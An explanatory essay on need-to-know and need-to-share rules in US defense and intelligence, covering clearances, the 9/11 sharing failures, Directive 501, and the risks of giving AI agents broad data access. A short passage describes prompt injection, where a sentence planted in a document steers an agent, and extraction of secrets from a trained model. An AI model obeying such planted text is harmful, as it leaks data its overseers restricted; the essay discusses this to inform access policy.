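# Need to know, need to share, and broad access for AI agents in defense and intelligence

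## Who may see secret information, and what AI agents change

Need to know is the rule that a person with a security clearance may see a secret only if a specific duty requires it. American defense and intelligence agencies apply it to everything from satellite photographs to the names of informants. A rival view, need to share, holds that withholding information from people who could use it is itself a security failure. It gained ground after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when investigators, including the 9/11 Commission, found that different agencies had held clues to the plot without connecting them. *Intelligence Information* (2011), a Congressional Research Service background report for members of Congress, describes the conflict as a paradox, because intelligence is worth having only if it reaches the people who need it, but sharing it more widely raises the risk of compromise.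 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of looking for the "sweet spot" between sharing information and protecting it.

AI agents have reopened the argument over who may see secret information. An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps by searching data and using software tools. It can read far more than any analyst, and its builders ask for *broad access*, meaning standing permission to read, and sometimes change, far more data than any single task requires. Officials must answer that request using rules that their predecessors wrote for people.

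### Clearance, level, compartment

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels for information, according to the harm that an official can reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who first classifies information needs written authority to do so and must be able to identify or describe the damage. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level.

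A clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. Under the Obama administration's order, a person also needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, in addition to a favorable finding of eligibility. The order defines need to know as a determination that the person requires "specific classified information" to carry out or assist a lawful government function. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this work-related requirement with "generalized curiosity". It also notes that officials sometimes make the determination for a whole office at once, which is much looser than deciding for each person.

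Some classified information is held in compartments, which require separate approval on top of a clearance, so a person with a top secret clearance may still have no right to see it. Under the executive order, these compartments are called special access programs. Unless the President decides otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies can create one, and they must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum". They must usually also find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. The number of people with access must stay reasonably small. Intelligence agencies have many compartments of their own, known as sensitive compartmented information, or SCI.

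Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, explains the purpose of the need-to-know rule using the example of a colleague who works on Iraq. In German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets*, he says that such an analyst should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Even a loyal analyst might be bribed or grow careless, and the rule limits the damage to secrets about Iraq.

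The rules both restrict and encourage sharing. The Obama administration's order requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, and it lets one agency pass another's material to a third without asking, unless the originator has marked it as needing consent. It also requires procedures to prevent unnecessary access. Advocates of sharing and advocates of secrecy can therefore both quote the order, and most of their disagreement is about who counts as needing which information.

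### Three levels of network

Classified files are stored on networks that roughly match the classification levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the Pentagon's main data services, and its 2023 *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* lists three relevant networks. NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified traffic, such as personnel and logistics records, and exchanges data with the public Internet through controlled access points. SIPRNet carries information up to secret. JWICS carries top secret information and SCI.

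Moving a file between classification levels takes what DISA calls a cross-domain solution, a controlled interface that transfers data between networks by hand or automatically. An authorizing official also has to accept the security risk of running a new system before anyone connects it to one of these networks. The separation between networks can be physical. In the National Security Agency's operations center in 2006, a switch let one person move between four separate networks, two of them unclassified, one secret and one top secret.

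The networks enforce classification level but do much less to enforce need to know. A sailor with a SIPRNet account is cleared to handle information at that network's level, but whether he can open the files of an office on the other side of the world depends on what permissions, if any, somebody has set on them. An AI agent on the same network would start from the same position.

### Least privilege

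Computer security has its own rule, called least privilege, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. The rule also helps investigators after something goes wrong, because they have fewer programs to check if few had the privilege in question. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* also recommends that a system start by allowing no access, so that access always has to be justified.

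Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege. The two share a logic, but need to know limits what a person learns, while least privilege limits what a program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder define access as the ability to *make use* of stored information, and they distinguish forms of it, such as permission to read and permission to write. The executive order defines access as the ability or opportunity to *gain knowledge*.

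A backup program that copies every file on a secret server each night learns nothing in the sense that matters to a security officer, so need to know hardly applies to it. Least privilege does apply, because the program must read every file but has no reason to alter the originals or send copies to an outside address. A careful administrator therefore removes both abilities. An officer who describes a covert operation to a friend violates need to know in a way that no computer permission could have prevented.

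An agent falls under both rules but fits neither neatly. It spreads knowledge by reading files and telling a person what was in them, and it may also act by sending messages, editing records or running other programs. The Obama administration's order grants access to a "person", who has passed a review and signed an agreement, and it treats automated systems as places that hold information and must keep unauthorized people out. If an agent reads a thousand secret reports and gives its user one paragraph, it is unclear whether the test of need to know should apply to the paragraph, which is all the user has learned, or to the thousand reports. There was little reason to ask this in 2009, when the order was written. An agency would want something close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release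 them.

### How an agent works, and why its builders want broad access

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file by itself. A person types in a goal, and ordinary software around the model adds a list of available tools, such as searching a database, opening a document, or sending a message. The model then produces a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request, using whatever account and permissions the operator has given it, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the software stops it.

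An administrator can enforce an agent's permissions in the software around the model, so that they do not depend on the model behaving well. But everything the agent reads becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step, so a sentence planted in a document can act as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection.

It also matters a great deal whether the secrets are inside the model or outside it. If engineers train a model on an agency's files, someone who isn't allowed to see those files may be able to extract their contents by asking the right question. Raymond told German that if every analyst's assistant had all of an agency's secrets in it, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the documents stay in a separate library and the software looks up relevant passages for the model to use in its answer. Many secure systems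 then erase the session. The Iraq analyst's assistant searches a library of documents for her tasks. If she asks about China, it finds nothing, because the library holds nothing on China and the model has never trained on such files.

This preserves the compartment, but somebody had to decide beforehand what to put in the library. That is easy enough for a question about Iraq, but it may be impossible for an open-ended investigation. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find out who controls a freighter that keeps switching off its transponder. The agent searches shipping records and finds a shell company, then searches for the company and finds a director. A search for the director's name turns up an old banking inquiry by an office that has never dealt with ships. No one could have listed that inquiry as a required record before the investigation began, because only the third search pointed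 to it.

This explains the request for broad access. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the dilemma to German as "kind of a Catch-22" because a system cannot do its job with too little data, but one with enough data holds too much information.

The argument for broad access predates AI agents. In 2005 the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wrote, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the providers of information on a network "cannot know for sure when a user 'needs' a particular piece". It concluded that users should get everything broadly available on the network within their clearance, subject to privacy rules. The commission had human analysts in mind, and a human analyst with access to a million files still reads only a few dozen a day. That slow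 pace limited exposure in practice, although it was never a security measure, and an agent removes that limit.

A middle course is for the agent to ask a person for access to each new set of records as it needs them, and to lose that access when the task ends. This is closer to least privilege and probably right for many tasks, but someone must be available to judge every request. A more serious problem is that the agent must know which records to request. In the freighter case, it could ask for the banking inquiry only if it had already found the director's name there through an index, and in sensitive work the index can itself be secret.

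### A test for granting access

The choice can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the chance, over a year say, that access improves a result, and *B* the gain if it does. Let *q* be the chance that access leads to a leak or a harmful act, and *L* the loss if it does. Then grant access if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *L*.

The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The first row is for one analyst who wants one file series, a set of documents that an office keeps together because they share a subject or come from the same activity. The other rows are for an agent that reads 100 file series.

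| Case (invented numbers) | *p* | *B* | *p* × *B* | *q* | *L* | *q* × *L* | Grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst, one series | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | Yes |
| One agent, 100 series | 0.02 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Same agent, leak more likely | 0.02 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.0025 | 50,000 | 125 | No |
| Same agent, files three times as harmful together | 0.02 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 150,000 | 150 | No |

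The analyst's case shows how need to know and need to share can lead to different decisions. She has a one in fifty chance of getting any use out of the file. A strict reading of need to know would deny her access, because she cannot name a duty that requires the file. The calculation favors access by a factor of two. Least privilege works well as a first pass at the same calculation. If a permission has no chance of helping with the task, such as write access for an agent that only has to read, then *p* is zero, any risk outweighs the gain, and the permission should be removed.

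Moving from the analyst to the agent multiplies both sides by a hundred, so the answer stays the same. It would change if *q* more than doubled, or if losing the files together did more than twice the total harm of losing each separately. Smaller increases in both could also change it. Either increase is plausible. An agent can fail in ways that a cleared employee does not, and there is no long record from which to estimate how often. The principle of combined harm is in the Obama administration's order, which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone.

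But the gain can also grow faster than the number of files, and the case for sharing rests on that possibility. The Bush administration's 2007 information-sharing strategy, which the Congressional Research Service also quotes, held that information acquired for one purpose might give "unique insights" when combined with seemingly unrelated information. Or the gain may grow much more slowly, if ninety of the hundred series never bear on the agent's work. The hundredfold figure for *B* is the most generous assumption in the table.

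Giving one agent broad access also concentrates the loss in a single leak, which the averages do not show. If a hundred analysts each have one series, at these odds the agency should expect a leak about once in ten years, with a loss of 500. If one agent has all hundred series, the agency should expect a leak about once in a thousand years, with a loss of 50,000. The average yearly loss is 50 either way. But an agency can recover from losing one network of informants and may not recover from losing a hundred at once, which is a reason to set a ceiling on *L* as well as require a favorable sum. The thousand-year figure also may not hold once many offices run copies of the same agent, since the copies share the same flaws.

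Nobody estimates these four numbers precisely, and agencies do not publish attempts to. The inequality still helps sort out disagreements. Some are factual disagreements about how often extra access has improved a result and how often it has led to a leak. Others arise from people's positions. The office that recruited an informant sees *L* very clearly and gets little of *B*, while the analyst who wants the informant's report is in the opposite situation, so the two will reach different answers even though both calculate honestly. A review of American secrecy since 2001 therefore has to ask both whether wider access helps and who decides.

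## The September 11 failures and the call to share

Much of the argument for wider sharing rests on how US agencies handled a few facts about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the five hijackers who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. CIA officers had known since early 2000 that Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, held a US visa. The FBI began searching for him in the United States only in the last days of August 2001.

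### From Kuala Lumpur to New York

In December 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, detected Mihdhar's movements. He went on to Kuala Lumpur, where a surveillance team photographed him with other suspected al-Qaeda operatives. U.S. intelligence lost track of three of the men when they left for Bangkok on January 8, 2000. In March the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January.

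The FBI had lent several employees to the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden. One of them, an agent whom the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) calls Dwight, drafted a report to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. Only the CIA could release the report, and it never did. A few days later, Dwight asked whether the report was going out or whether he should redo it. The OIG found no record of an answer, and nobody it interviewed remembered the draft. Meanwhile, the CIA recorded in a cable that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI, but as far as the OIG could tell, they had not. The draft came to light only in February 2004, when OIG staff noticed its title in a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened, according to *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of the OIG's review of the FBI.

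Mihdhar and Hazmi settled in San Diego under their own names. They rented an apartment, opened bank accounts and took flying lessons, and Hazmi's number was listed in the local telephone directory. In May 2000 they moved into the home of an FBI informant as lodgers. The informant's handler later said he had heard only their first names, had asked for their surnames, and did not pursue the matter when he did not get them.

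In January 2001 a source working for both agencies recognized an operative called Khallad in the Malaysian photographs. Investigators already believed that Khallad had planned the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed seventeen sailors in October 2000. This tied Mihdhar's companions to an open murder case, but the FBI has maintained that it did not learn of the identification until shortly before the September attacks.

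On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst took three of the photographs to the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. A colleague on loan to the CIA and a CIA analyst went with her. The agents asked why anyone had been following the people in the photographs and where the rest of the pictures were. The FBI analyst had found NSA reports on the Malaysian trip, but written conditions on their use, called caveats, barred her from passing the contents to criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. She told the agents that she could not say more because of "the wall". The CIA analyst knew much more but kept quiet, and the FBI analyst had assumed that he would speak up if he knew anything. He later explained that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

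On August 22 the FBI analyst and her colleague at the CIA discovered that Mihdhar had entered the country in January 2000 and again on July 4, 2001. Mihdhar and Hazmi went on a watchlist two days later. On August 28 the analyst asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, and a supervisor there copied her request to the Cole investigators. One of them wanted to join the search. She told him that the wall excluded him because he was a criminal agent, and that he had to destroy his copy. After asking FBI lawyers, she added that only intelligence agents could even sit in on an interview with Mihdhar. She did not tell him that she had already obtained permission to share the NSA reports with criminal agents. The search went ahead without him and without urgency, and it had not come close to finding either man by September 11.

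### The wall

The wall was the set of barriers between FBI agents who gathered intelligence and the agents and prosecutors who built criminal cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces these barriers to a determination to prevent more spying on Americans after the FBI's covert program against domestic organizations and dissidents, which ran from 1956 to 1971. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court that can approve wiretaps on suspected agents of foreign powers without the proof of a crime that an ordinary warrant needs.

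Judges worried that prosecutors would use the new court as a shortcut. They read the act to require that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of any wiretap it authorized. If a prosecution became the main purpose, the FISA court could end the surveillance and a trial court could throw out the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could be told what a wiretap had produced but could not direct it. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures based on this understanding.

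Testifying to the 9/11 Commission in April 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed those procedures and a memorandum that Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick had signed in March 1995. According to OODA Loop's paraphrase, he called the wall the most important structural obstacle to preventing the attacks. The charge was awkward for the Commission because Gorelick was by then a member. In *9/11*, a column for National Journal, Taylor replied that courts had established the basis for the wall well before her memorandum.

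Grewe (2004), who reviewed the documents as a member of the Commission's staff, found in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* that Gorelick's memorandum covered only two New York cases, neither of which still existed in 2001. Reno's procedures applied only to what the FBI collected in its own intelligence investigations, not to CIA or NSA reports, and did not limit what FBI agents could tell each other. They required the FBI to notify prosecutors when it found evidence of a serious federal crime, and restricted only the advice prosecutors could give in return. Ashcroft's own deputy had reaffirmed the procedures on August 6, 2001. Grewe concluded that Ashcroft's testimony "did not fairly and accurately reflect" what the 1995 documents meant for the events of that summer. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarized her monograph, called his version "an erroneous oversimplification".

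Three other things had made the wall much more restrictive than the 1995 procedures. The first was FBI agents' habit of asking the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which presented wiretap applications to the FISA court, for permission to talk to prosecutors. Reno's procedures had denied the office that role, but it usually advised against contact, and the FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". A working group proposed in 1997 that Reno restate her rules, but its members decided that a memorandum saying "And I really mean it this time" would be pointless.

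The FISA court added its own restrictions in 2000, after learning that the FBI had made numerous errors in its applications. It barred anyone from sharing material from wiretaps related to bin Laden with prosecutors, or with FBI agents on related criminal cases, without the court's permission. Everyone who saw the material had to acknowledge these limits by signing a form that one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

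NSA's caveats were the third addition. In December 1999 Reno authorized surveillance of three people overseas, on condition that the resulting reports carry a restrictive caveat. NSA found it too complicated to work out which reports those were, so it put the caveat on everything it issued about bin Laden. The reports on Mihdhar therefore carried it, although none of them fell under Reno's order.

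Rules, a misreading of the rules, and habit each explain part of the failure to share information about Mihdhar. In January 2000, a rule barred Dwight and his FBI colleagues from passing on CIA information without permission, even by telephone. Nobody has explained why permission never came. The NSA caveat in June 2001 also restricted sharing, but anyone could ask for an exception. The FBI analyst did not ask until late August, and then she got one. The CIA analyst kept silent out of habit. His information carried no caveat, and he never asked his superiors whether he could share it. In August, the FBI misread the rules when it kept the Cole investigator out of the search, because he could have looked for Mihdhar under the Cole case, which was already open.

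Ashcroft was more accurate about the atmosphere than about the documents. In March 2001 the FISA court barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it because of errors in applications, and the Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* describes agents who held back in August because they feared the same treatment. That fear was reasonable, and it probably explains why the analyst read the rules so strictly. It does not explain why the CIA withheld information about the visa from the entire FBI, including its intelligence agents, in January 2000.

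Fear of the FISA court also shaped the case of Zacarias Moussaoui that summer. Moussaoui was a flight student with little flying experience who wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. Immigration officers had arrested him for overstaying his visa, and FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters told them not to open a criminal case because it might make the FISA court less willing to grant a warrant. Neither the law nor Reno's procedures prevented a criminal case. When headquarters later gave up on getting a FISA warrant, the agents could have asked for an ordinary criminal warrant, but according to Grewe no one thought of it.

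Congress had loosened the "primary purpose" test in October 2001, and an appeals court removed most of what remained of the wall a year later. FAS inferred from Grewe's findings that changing the law might not solve the problem if the law had not caused it.

### Too little access, or too little attention

The Cole investigators lacked access, even though they had a murder case, a good reason to ask about the photographs, and colleagues in the room who could have answered their questions. The FBI employees working inside the CIA did have access. Computer records showed that four of them, Dwight included, had opened cables or the draft report that mentioned Mihdhar's visa, but all four told the OIG that they did not remember learning about it. One said he had tried to read every cable the unit received but there were too many for one person. Another chose what to read mainly from the subject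 lines.

The FBI also lost track of information that it had properly received. Its headquarters was told in January 2000 that Mihdhar had met suspected al-Qaeda operatives in Malaysia. That information remained in paper copies of a briefing and in one official's email, where other agents' searches would not find it. NSA held information that would have helped identify Hazmi in January 2000. According to *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganizing the government in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, this information was available to anyone who asked, but no one did. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* found that the FBI had no effective analytical program before the attacks.

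Most of the failures of 2000, apart from the blocked report, were therefore failures of attention, while those of June and August 2001 were mainly failures of access. Some people could see the visa but had no reason to care about it, and others had a reason to care but could not see it. Wider distribution helps the second group but may make things harder for the first by giving them more to read. The Commission noted that by 2004 officials anxious not to repeat the mistakes of September 11 were circulating nearly every reported threat, however dubious, as far up as the President. The problem of attention came up again after the attempt to bomb an airliner in December 2009.

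An AI agent might have helped with the first problem. It could have read every cable instead of choosing which to read by subject line, and it could have checked the names of al-Qaeda suspects against visa records if someone had told it to. But it could not have shared CIA and NSA files with the Cole investigators unless someone had first given it permission.

Nobody can say whether finding the two men would have stopped the attacks. The OIG found no evidence that any agency had specific intelligence about the plot, and Mihdhar might have told an interviewer nothing. The Commission thought "information sharing" described the failure too narrowly. In every case it examined, no one was in charge and able to draw information from the whole government, assign tasks and follow them up. It recommended a National Counterterrorism Center to do that, and treated sharing as a separate reform.

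### The Commission's case against need to know

The Commission argued that need to know depends on the assumptions that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information and that the danger of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. It considered both assumptions relics of the Cold War, when agencies could specialize in counting Soviet tanks and missiles and send one another finished reports.

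The Commission also noted that officials who share too much risk criminal, civil or administrative penalties and can expect little reward, while those who withhold too much risk nothing. No one bears the long-term consequences of overclassification either. Officials who respond to these incentives will withhold too much, even if they are honest and careful.

When applying the test for granting access, *p* × *B* > *q* × *L*, such an official counts the loss *L* in full, because a leak could end her career, but little of the gain *B*, because others get the credit for a solved case. She may therefore refuse a request that the government as a whole should grant.

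The argument shows which way officials will err, but not by how much. The Commission acknowledged that spies were still a danger, but in its case for sharing it did not estimate how often wider access would cause a leak or how bad one would be. It had spent months studying the damage from withholding information, and had no comparable disaster from sharing to study.

### The network and the 2004 act

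The Commission proposed a decentralized network to replace the existing arrangement, in which each agency kept a database mainly for its own people. Agencies would keep their databases, but users could search them across agency lines. Controls would apply to particular data rather than the whole network. Report writers would separate the information from how the agency had obtained it, and would begin with the information in the most shareable form that was still meaningful. Readers could request more detail, and requests would be granted or denied under the network's rules. The system would record who had looked at what.

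If such a network had existed in June 2001, a Cole investigator who searched for Mihdhar might have seen at once that he had a US visa and had attended a meeting in Malaysia, without seeing the source of either fact. The investigator could then have asked for the surveillance reports. If the CIA had refused, there would at least have been a record that a murder investigator had asked. The Commission thought it essential that investigators see these basic facts first, because people cannot ask about something they don't know exists.

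It credited the idea to a task force of specialists in national security, technology and law, assembled by the Markle Foundation, a private charity. On the task force's behalf, *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'* (Dempsey, 2004) discussed a sharing network together with guidelines on privacy and due process, internal oversight and scrutiny by Congress. The task force saw these protections as a condition of sharing, because agencies and the public would otherwise not trust the network enough for it to work.

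Congress adopted much of this in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act ordered the President to create an "Information Sharing Environment" for terrorism information, linking federal, state, local and tribal agencies and private companies. It required privacy guidelines and called for user authentication, access controls and audits. It created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to oversee all the intelligence agencies, and charged the DNI with ensuring "maximum availability of and access to intelligence information" consistent with national security.

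The act put a program manager in charge of the new environment for a two-year term but gave the manager little authority to make agencies share. The position came with no budget and no executive power over the agencies' programs. Disputes the manager could not settle would probably go to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that reviews federal spending. A council of agency officials had meanwhile produced an initial plan for sharing terrorism information, which one of the council's senior members called a "plan to make a plan".

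### Sharing as risk management

That remark appears in the second major review of the period, by the commission President Bush had appointed to find out why American intelligence had misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of the commission's report (WMD Commission, 2005), extended the argument beyond terrorism. The commission had found that early doubts about Curveball, an informant whose claims about Iraqi weapons proved false, did not circulate widely among analysts, so restrictions on reporting had hidden a reason to disbelieve him.

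The WMD Commission was blunter than its predecessor about who should decide what to share. It disliked the word "sharing" because it suggests that the agency that collects information owns it. It argued that officials hold information in trust for the nation and have only the authority over it that the President or the law gives them. Under its proposal, agencies would have to submit everything to the shared environment, with suitable controls, and anyone who wanted to withhold something would have to prove that doing so was clearly in the nation's interest.

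It also expressed more concern about leaks. It warned that even an accidental disclosure could mean "dead agents", or the loss of a technical system that had cost billions of dollars and taken more than a decade to acquire. It predicted that limiting access would often be the right decision, but objected to letting the collecting agency decide, because that agency was an interested party. The two sides of the question usually had separate chains of command that met only at the top of an organization, where managers had no time for small disputes, so these went unresolved and the information wasn't shared.

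The WMD Commission proposed an alternative it called risk management. One official under the DNI would be responsible for both sharing and security and accountable for failures of either kind. Most users could see everything broadly available at their clearance level. Only named readers could see exceptionally sensitive reports, but other analysts could use a catalog to find out roughly what existed and whom to ask, unless even a summary would reveal too much. Audits would check for unusual reading. The commission also suggested terminals that stored no data and could not write to a CD.

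This is a better proposal than replacing need to know with need to share, because it gives an official a reason to count both *B* and *L*. The official must still weigh losses that are hard to compare. A leak usually has a date and a culprit, but the harm from withholding may go unnoticed until an attack, and even then no one may trace it to the withholding. To strengthen the incentive to share, the commission suggested prizes for intelligence reports that many people used. Such a prize would not have encouraged anyone to share the report on Mihdhar's visa, because only a handful of readers needed it.

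### NSA's practical limits

Agencies that had to carry out these ideas met some obstacles that the commissions had treated lightly. In November 2005 an employee asked NSA's internal newsletter how NSA viewed the 9/11 Commission's call to replace need to know. NSA's *SID Mailbag* (2005) replied that need to know was "alive and well", but that the agency now understood it as "need-to-know in a need-to-share environment". The Intercept published the reply in 2018 from the files that Edward Snowden had taken.

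The rest of the reply was more specific than that phrase, which sounds like a way of changing nothing. NSA had tried to give more than thirty counterterrorism analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency access to a set of NSA databases. The connections lacked the bandwidth to pull the data, and servers and other hardware also caused problems. The analysts also needed training to understand and verify what was in the databases. An intercepted conversation can mislead a reader who does not know how NSA collected it or what is missing.

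The WMD Commission had written a few months earlier that the technology for a shared network was available "off the shelf" and that sometimes the best approach was to "just do it". NSA had an interest in keeping control of its material, so its list of difficulties deserves some suspicion. But it wrote the reply for its own staff, and in the same article it said that trial projects with other agencies had shown "very real value". It also encouraged analysts to share even unpublished findings, after evaluating them and applying the rules that protect information about Americans.

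Raw intercepts, to which no one has yet applied those rules, can however include the private conversations of people whom the government has no right to investigate. NSA was giving more outside analysts access by placing them under its own legal authority and supervision, but it held that it could not grant "wholesale access". The limits came from an executive order and a National Security Council directive that no one had substantially revised since 2001, so more bandwidth and better training would not have removed them.

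## Intelligence Community Directive 501 and the duty to provide

The 2004 act made the DNI responsible for spreading intelligence as widely as security allowed, but it didn't specify what agencies had to provide to one another. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) settled that question in Intelligence Community Directive 501, *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community*, which took effect on January 21, 2009. The directive treats everything that the intelligence agencies collect or write as a national asset, much as the WMD Commission had wanted.

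The directive creates three duties. An agency has a "responsibility to provide", meaning it must make its information findable by computer search and release as much of the content as it can. Its employees have responsibilities to discover information that might help their work and to request what they discover. The duties to discover and request respond to failures like the one in January 2000, when NSA held information that would have helped identify Hazmi and nobody asked for it.

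### Finding a record and reading it

ODNI defines discovery as learning that a record exists, without necessarily learning what is in it. Retrieval means getting the content. An agency must allow discovery of nearly everything, including unreviewed raw material, but it can withhold the content. For a sensitive report, a searcher may see only a few standard fields, perhaps a subject and a date. Those fields must give her enough detail to judge whether the report matters to her work and must come with instructions for requesting the rest.

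This is close to the catalog that the WMD Commission had proposed. Discovery rights belong to "authorized IC personnel" (IC stands for intelligence community), who are U.S. persons who work for an intelligence agency and have a suitable clearance and an assigned task that calls for the information. The head of each agency names them, and they can include contractors. Discovery rights might have helped the Cole investigators, but a criminal investigator at the FBI would have had them only if the bureau had named him.

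An agency head can exempt information from the catalog if revealing its existence would endanger a source or method, compromise an investigation, or violate privacy or other legal rules. The exemption applies immediately and lasts until the DNI rules on it, so an agency can withhold a record before justifying the decision. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), which followed the directive in May, partly remedies this by setting up boards of senior officials who can see even exempt information, unless the DNI decides otherwise. A board member can request an exempt record for a colleague who has no way of knowing it exists.

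### Who has to prove the need

Directive 501 kept need to know but shifted the burden of proof from the requester to the official in charge of the information, called a steward. The steward must accept the requester's statement of her role and assigned task as proof of need unless he has specific information to the contrary. He can refuse if a law or court order forbids release. Otherwise he can refuse only if the risk of release significantly outweighs her need, and he must support this with "specific, articulable facts". He must also weigh the risk of refusing, such as a mistaken analysis that misleads a policymaker.

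In the earlier test for granting access, a neutral official refuses when *q* × *L* is greater than *p* × *B*. A steward may refuse only when

*q* × *L* > *k* × *p* × *B*,

where *k* is a number above one that stands for "significantly". The directive gives no value for it. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent whose files were three times as harmful together had an expected loss of 150 against an expected gain of 100. A neutral official would turn it down, but a steward could do so only if *k* were below 1.5.

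The requirement to support a refusal with facts probably matters more than the size of *k*. A steward who wants to refuse needs evidence about *q* or *L*, and there is very little of it for a new kind of user. If the presumption covered AI agents, it would help them most when officials knew least about how they fail. The presumption makes sense for cleared employees, with whom the agencies have long experience, but it is much harder to defend for agents.

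The WMD Commission had proposed taking the decision away from the agency that collected the information, but the directive left it with a steward, who is a senior official of that agency. ODNI relied on the burden of proof and a right of appeal to correct for the steward's bias.

### One request, from search hit to ruling

Suppose the analyst investigating the freighter that keeps switching off its transponder works at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Her search for the shell company's director turns up an entry for a banking inquiry by the Treasury Department's intelligence office. The Treasury steward has not approved the inquiry in advance for automatic retrieval, so she can't open it immediately. She writes to him and copies two review boards, one representing her agency and one representing his.

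| Step | Business days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The steward refuses and explains why in writing | 10 | 10 |
| Her board consults her and decides whether to dispute the refusal | 5 | 15 |
| The two boards try to settle the dispute | 7 | 22 |
| The boards send the dispute to the DNI's office | 3 | 25 |
| A review group there completes the file and passes it to the DNI | 15 | 40 |
| The DNI rules in writing | No limit | – |

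A steward might refuse to share information because it came from a bank employee and only three people at the bank could have known it. The directive requires this kind of specific reason. The boards could then agree on a version that omits any details that might identify the employee. If they cannot agree, the DNI decides. If the dispute concerns a legal restriction, the boards get ten more days to consult lawyers, and the Attorney General may make the final decision.

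The dispute can therefore take eight weeks to reach the DNI, and by then the freighter will have unloaded. A requester can ask for faster treatment if, for example, lives are at stake, but there is no deadline in those cases either, only an instruction to make every effort.

The procedure is better suited to deciding whether an office should get a certain kind of record than to following up a single lead. Freedman, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee studying at the Army War College, reports in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Post-9/11 Intelligence Information Sharing* (2010) that many early disputes were about these broader questions of access. She quotes a January 2009 notice from the DNI, Mike McConnell, about a dispute process that began in November 2007. McConnell wrote that many cases had required policy changes or better technology, and that some had exposed problems across all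 the agencies. Freedman took this as evidence that some agencies were still unwilling to share. It could also mean that the process was identifying the right problems, and she found no published measures of progress that would settle the question.

AI agents could overwhelm this procedure, since one agent could produce more requests in an hour than a board of senior officials could consider in a year. Stewards would have to approve whole categories of records in advance or refuse them outright, which would eliminate the case-by-case judgment the directive depends on.

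### The airliner plot of December 2009

The directive was eleven months old when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit on December 25, 2009. The bomb in his underwear caught fire but did not explode. A month earlier his father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen intended to attack the United States.

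The White House published a summary of its review in January 2010. The review found that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) could see all the relevant information before the attack, but nobody had put together the pieces, which were scattered among a large volume of other reports. Someone had also misspelled Abdulmutallab's name, and the State Department at first believed that he had no valid visa. The review attributed the failure mainly to not connecting information, and much less to not sharing it.

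Others read the episode differently. According to Freedman, the chairs of the 9/11 Commission called it a failure to share, and the Congressional Research Service wrote that reviews had shown that serious obstacles to sharing remained. The Senate Intelligence Committee's review of May 2010 found fourteen failures, some in analysis and some in sharing. Analysts had missed connections between reports they held, but the CIA had also failed to distribute some key reports until after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile had kept an FBI analyst from opening relevant reports.

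Directive 501 could have done little about the missed connections. A steward's duty to grant requests applies only when someone makes a request, and a duty to discover information does not give analysts more time to read it. After the attack, the White House told the DNI to distribute intelligence reports "more quickly and widely". That may have been right for the reports that the CIA held back, but it gave more reading to analysts who had already missed the connection.

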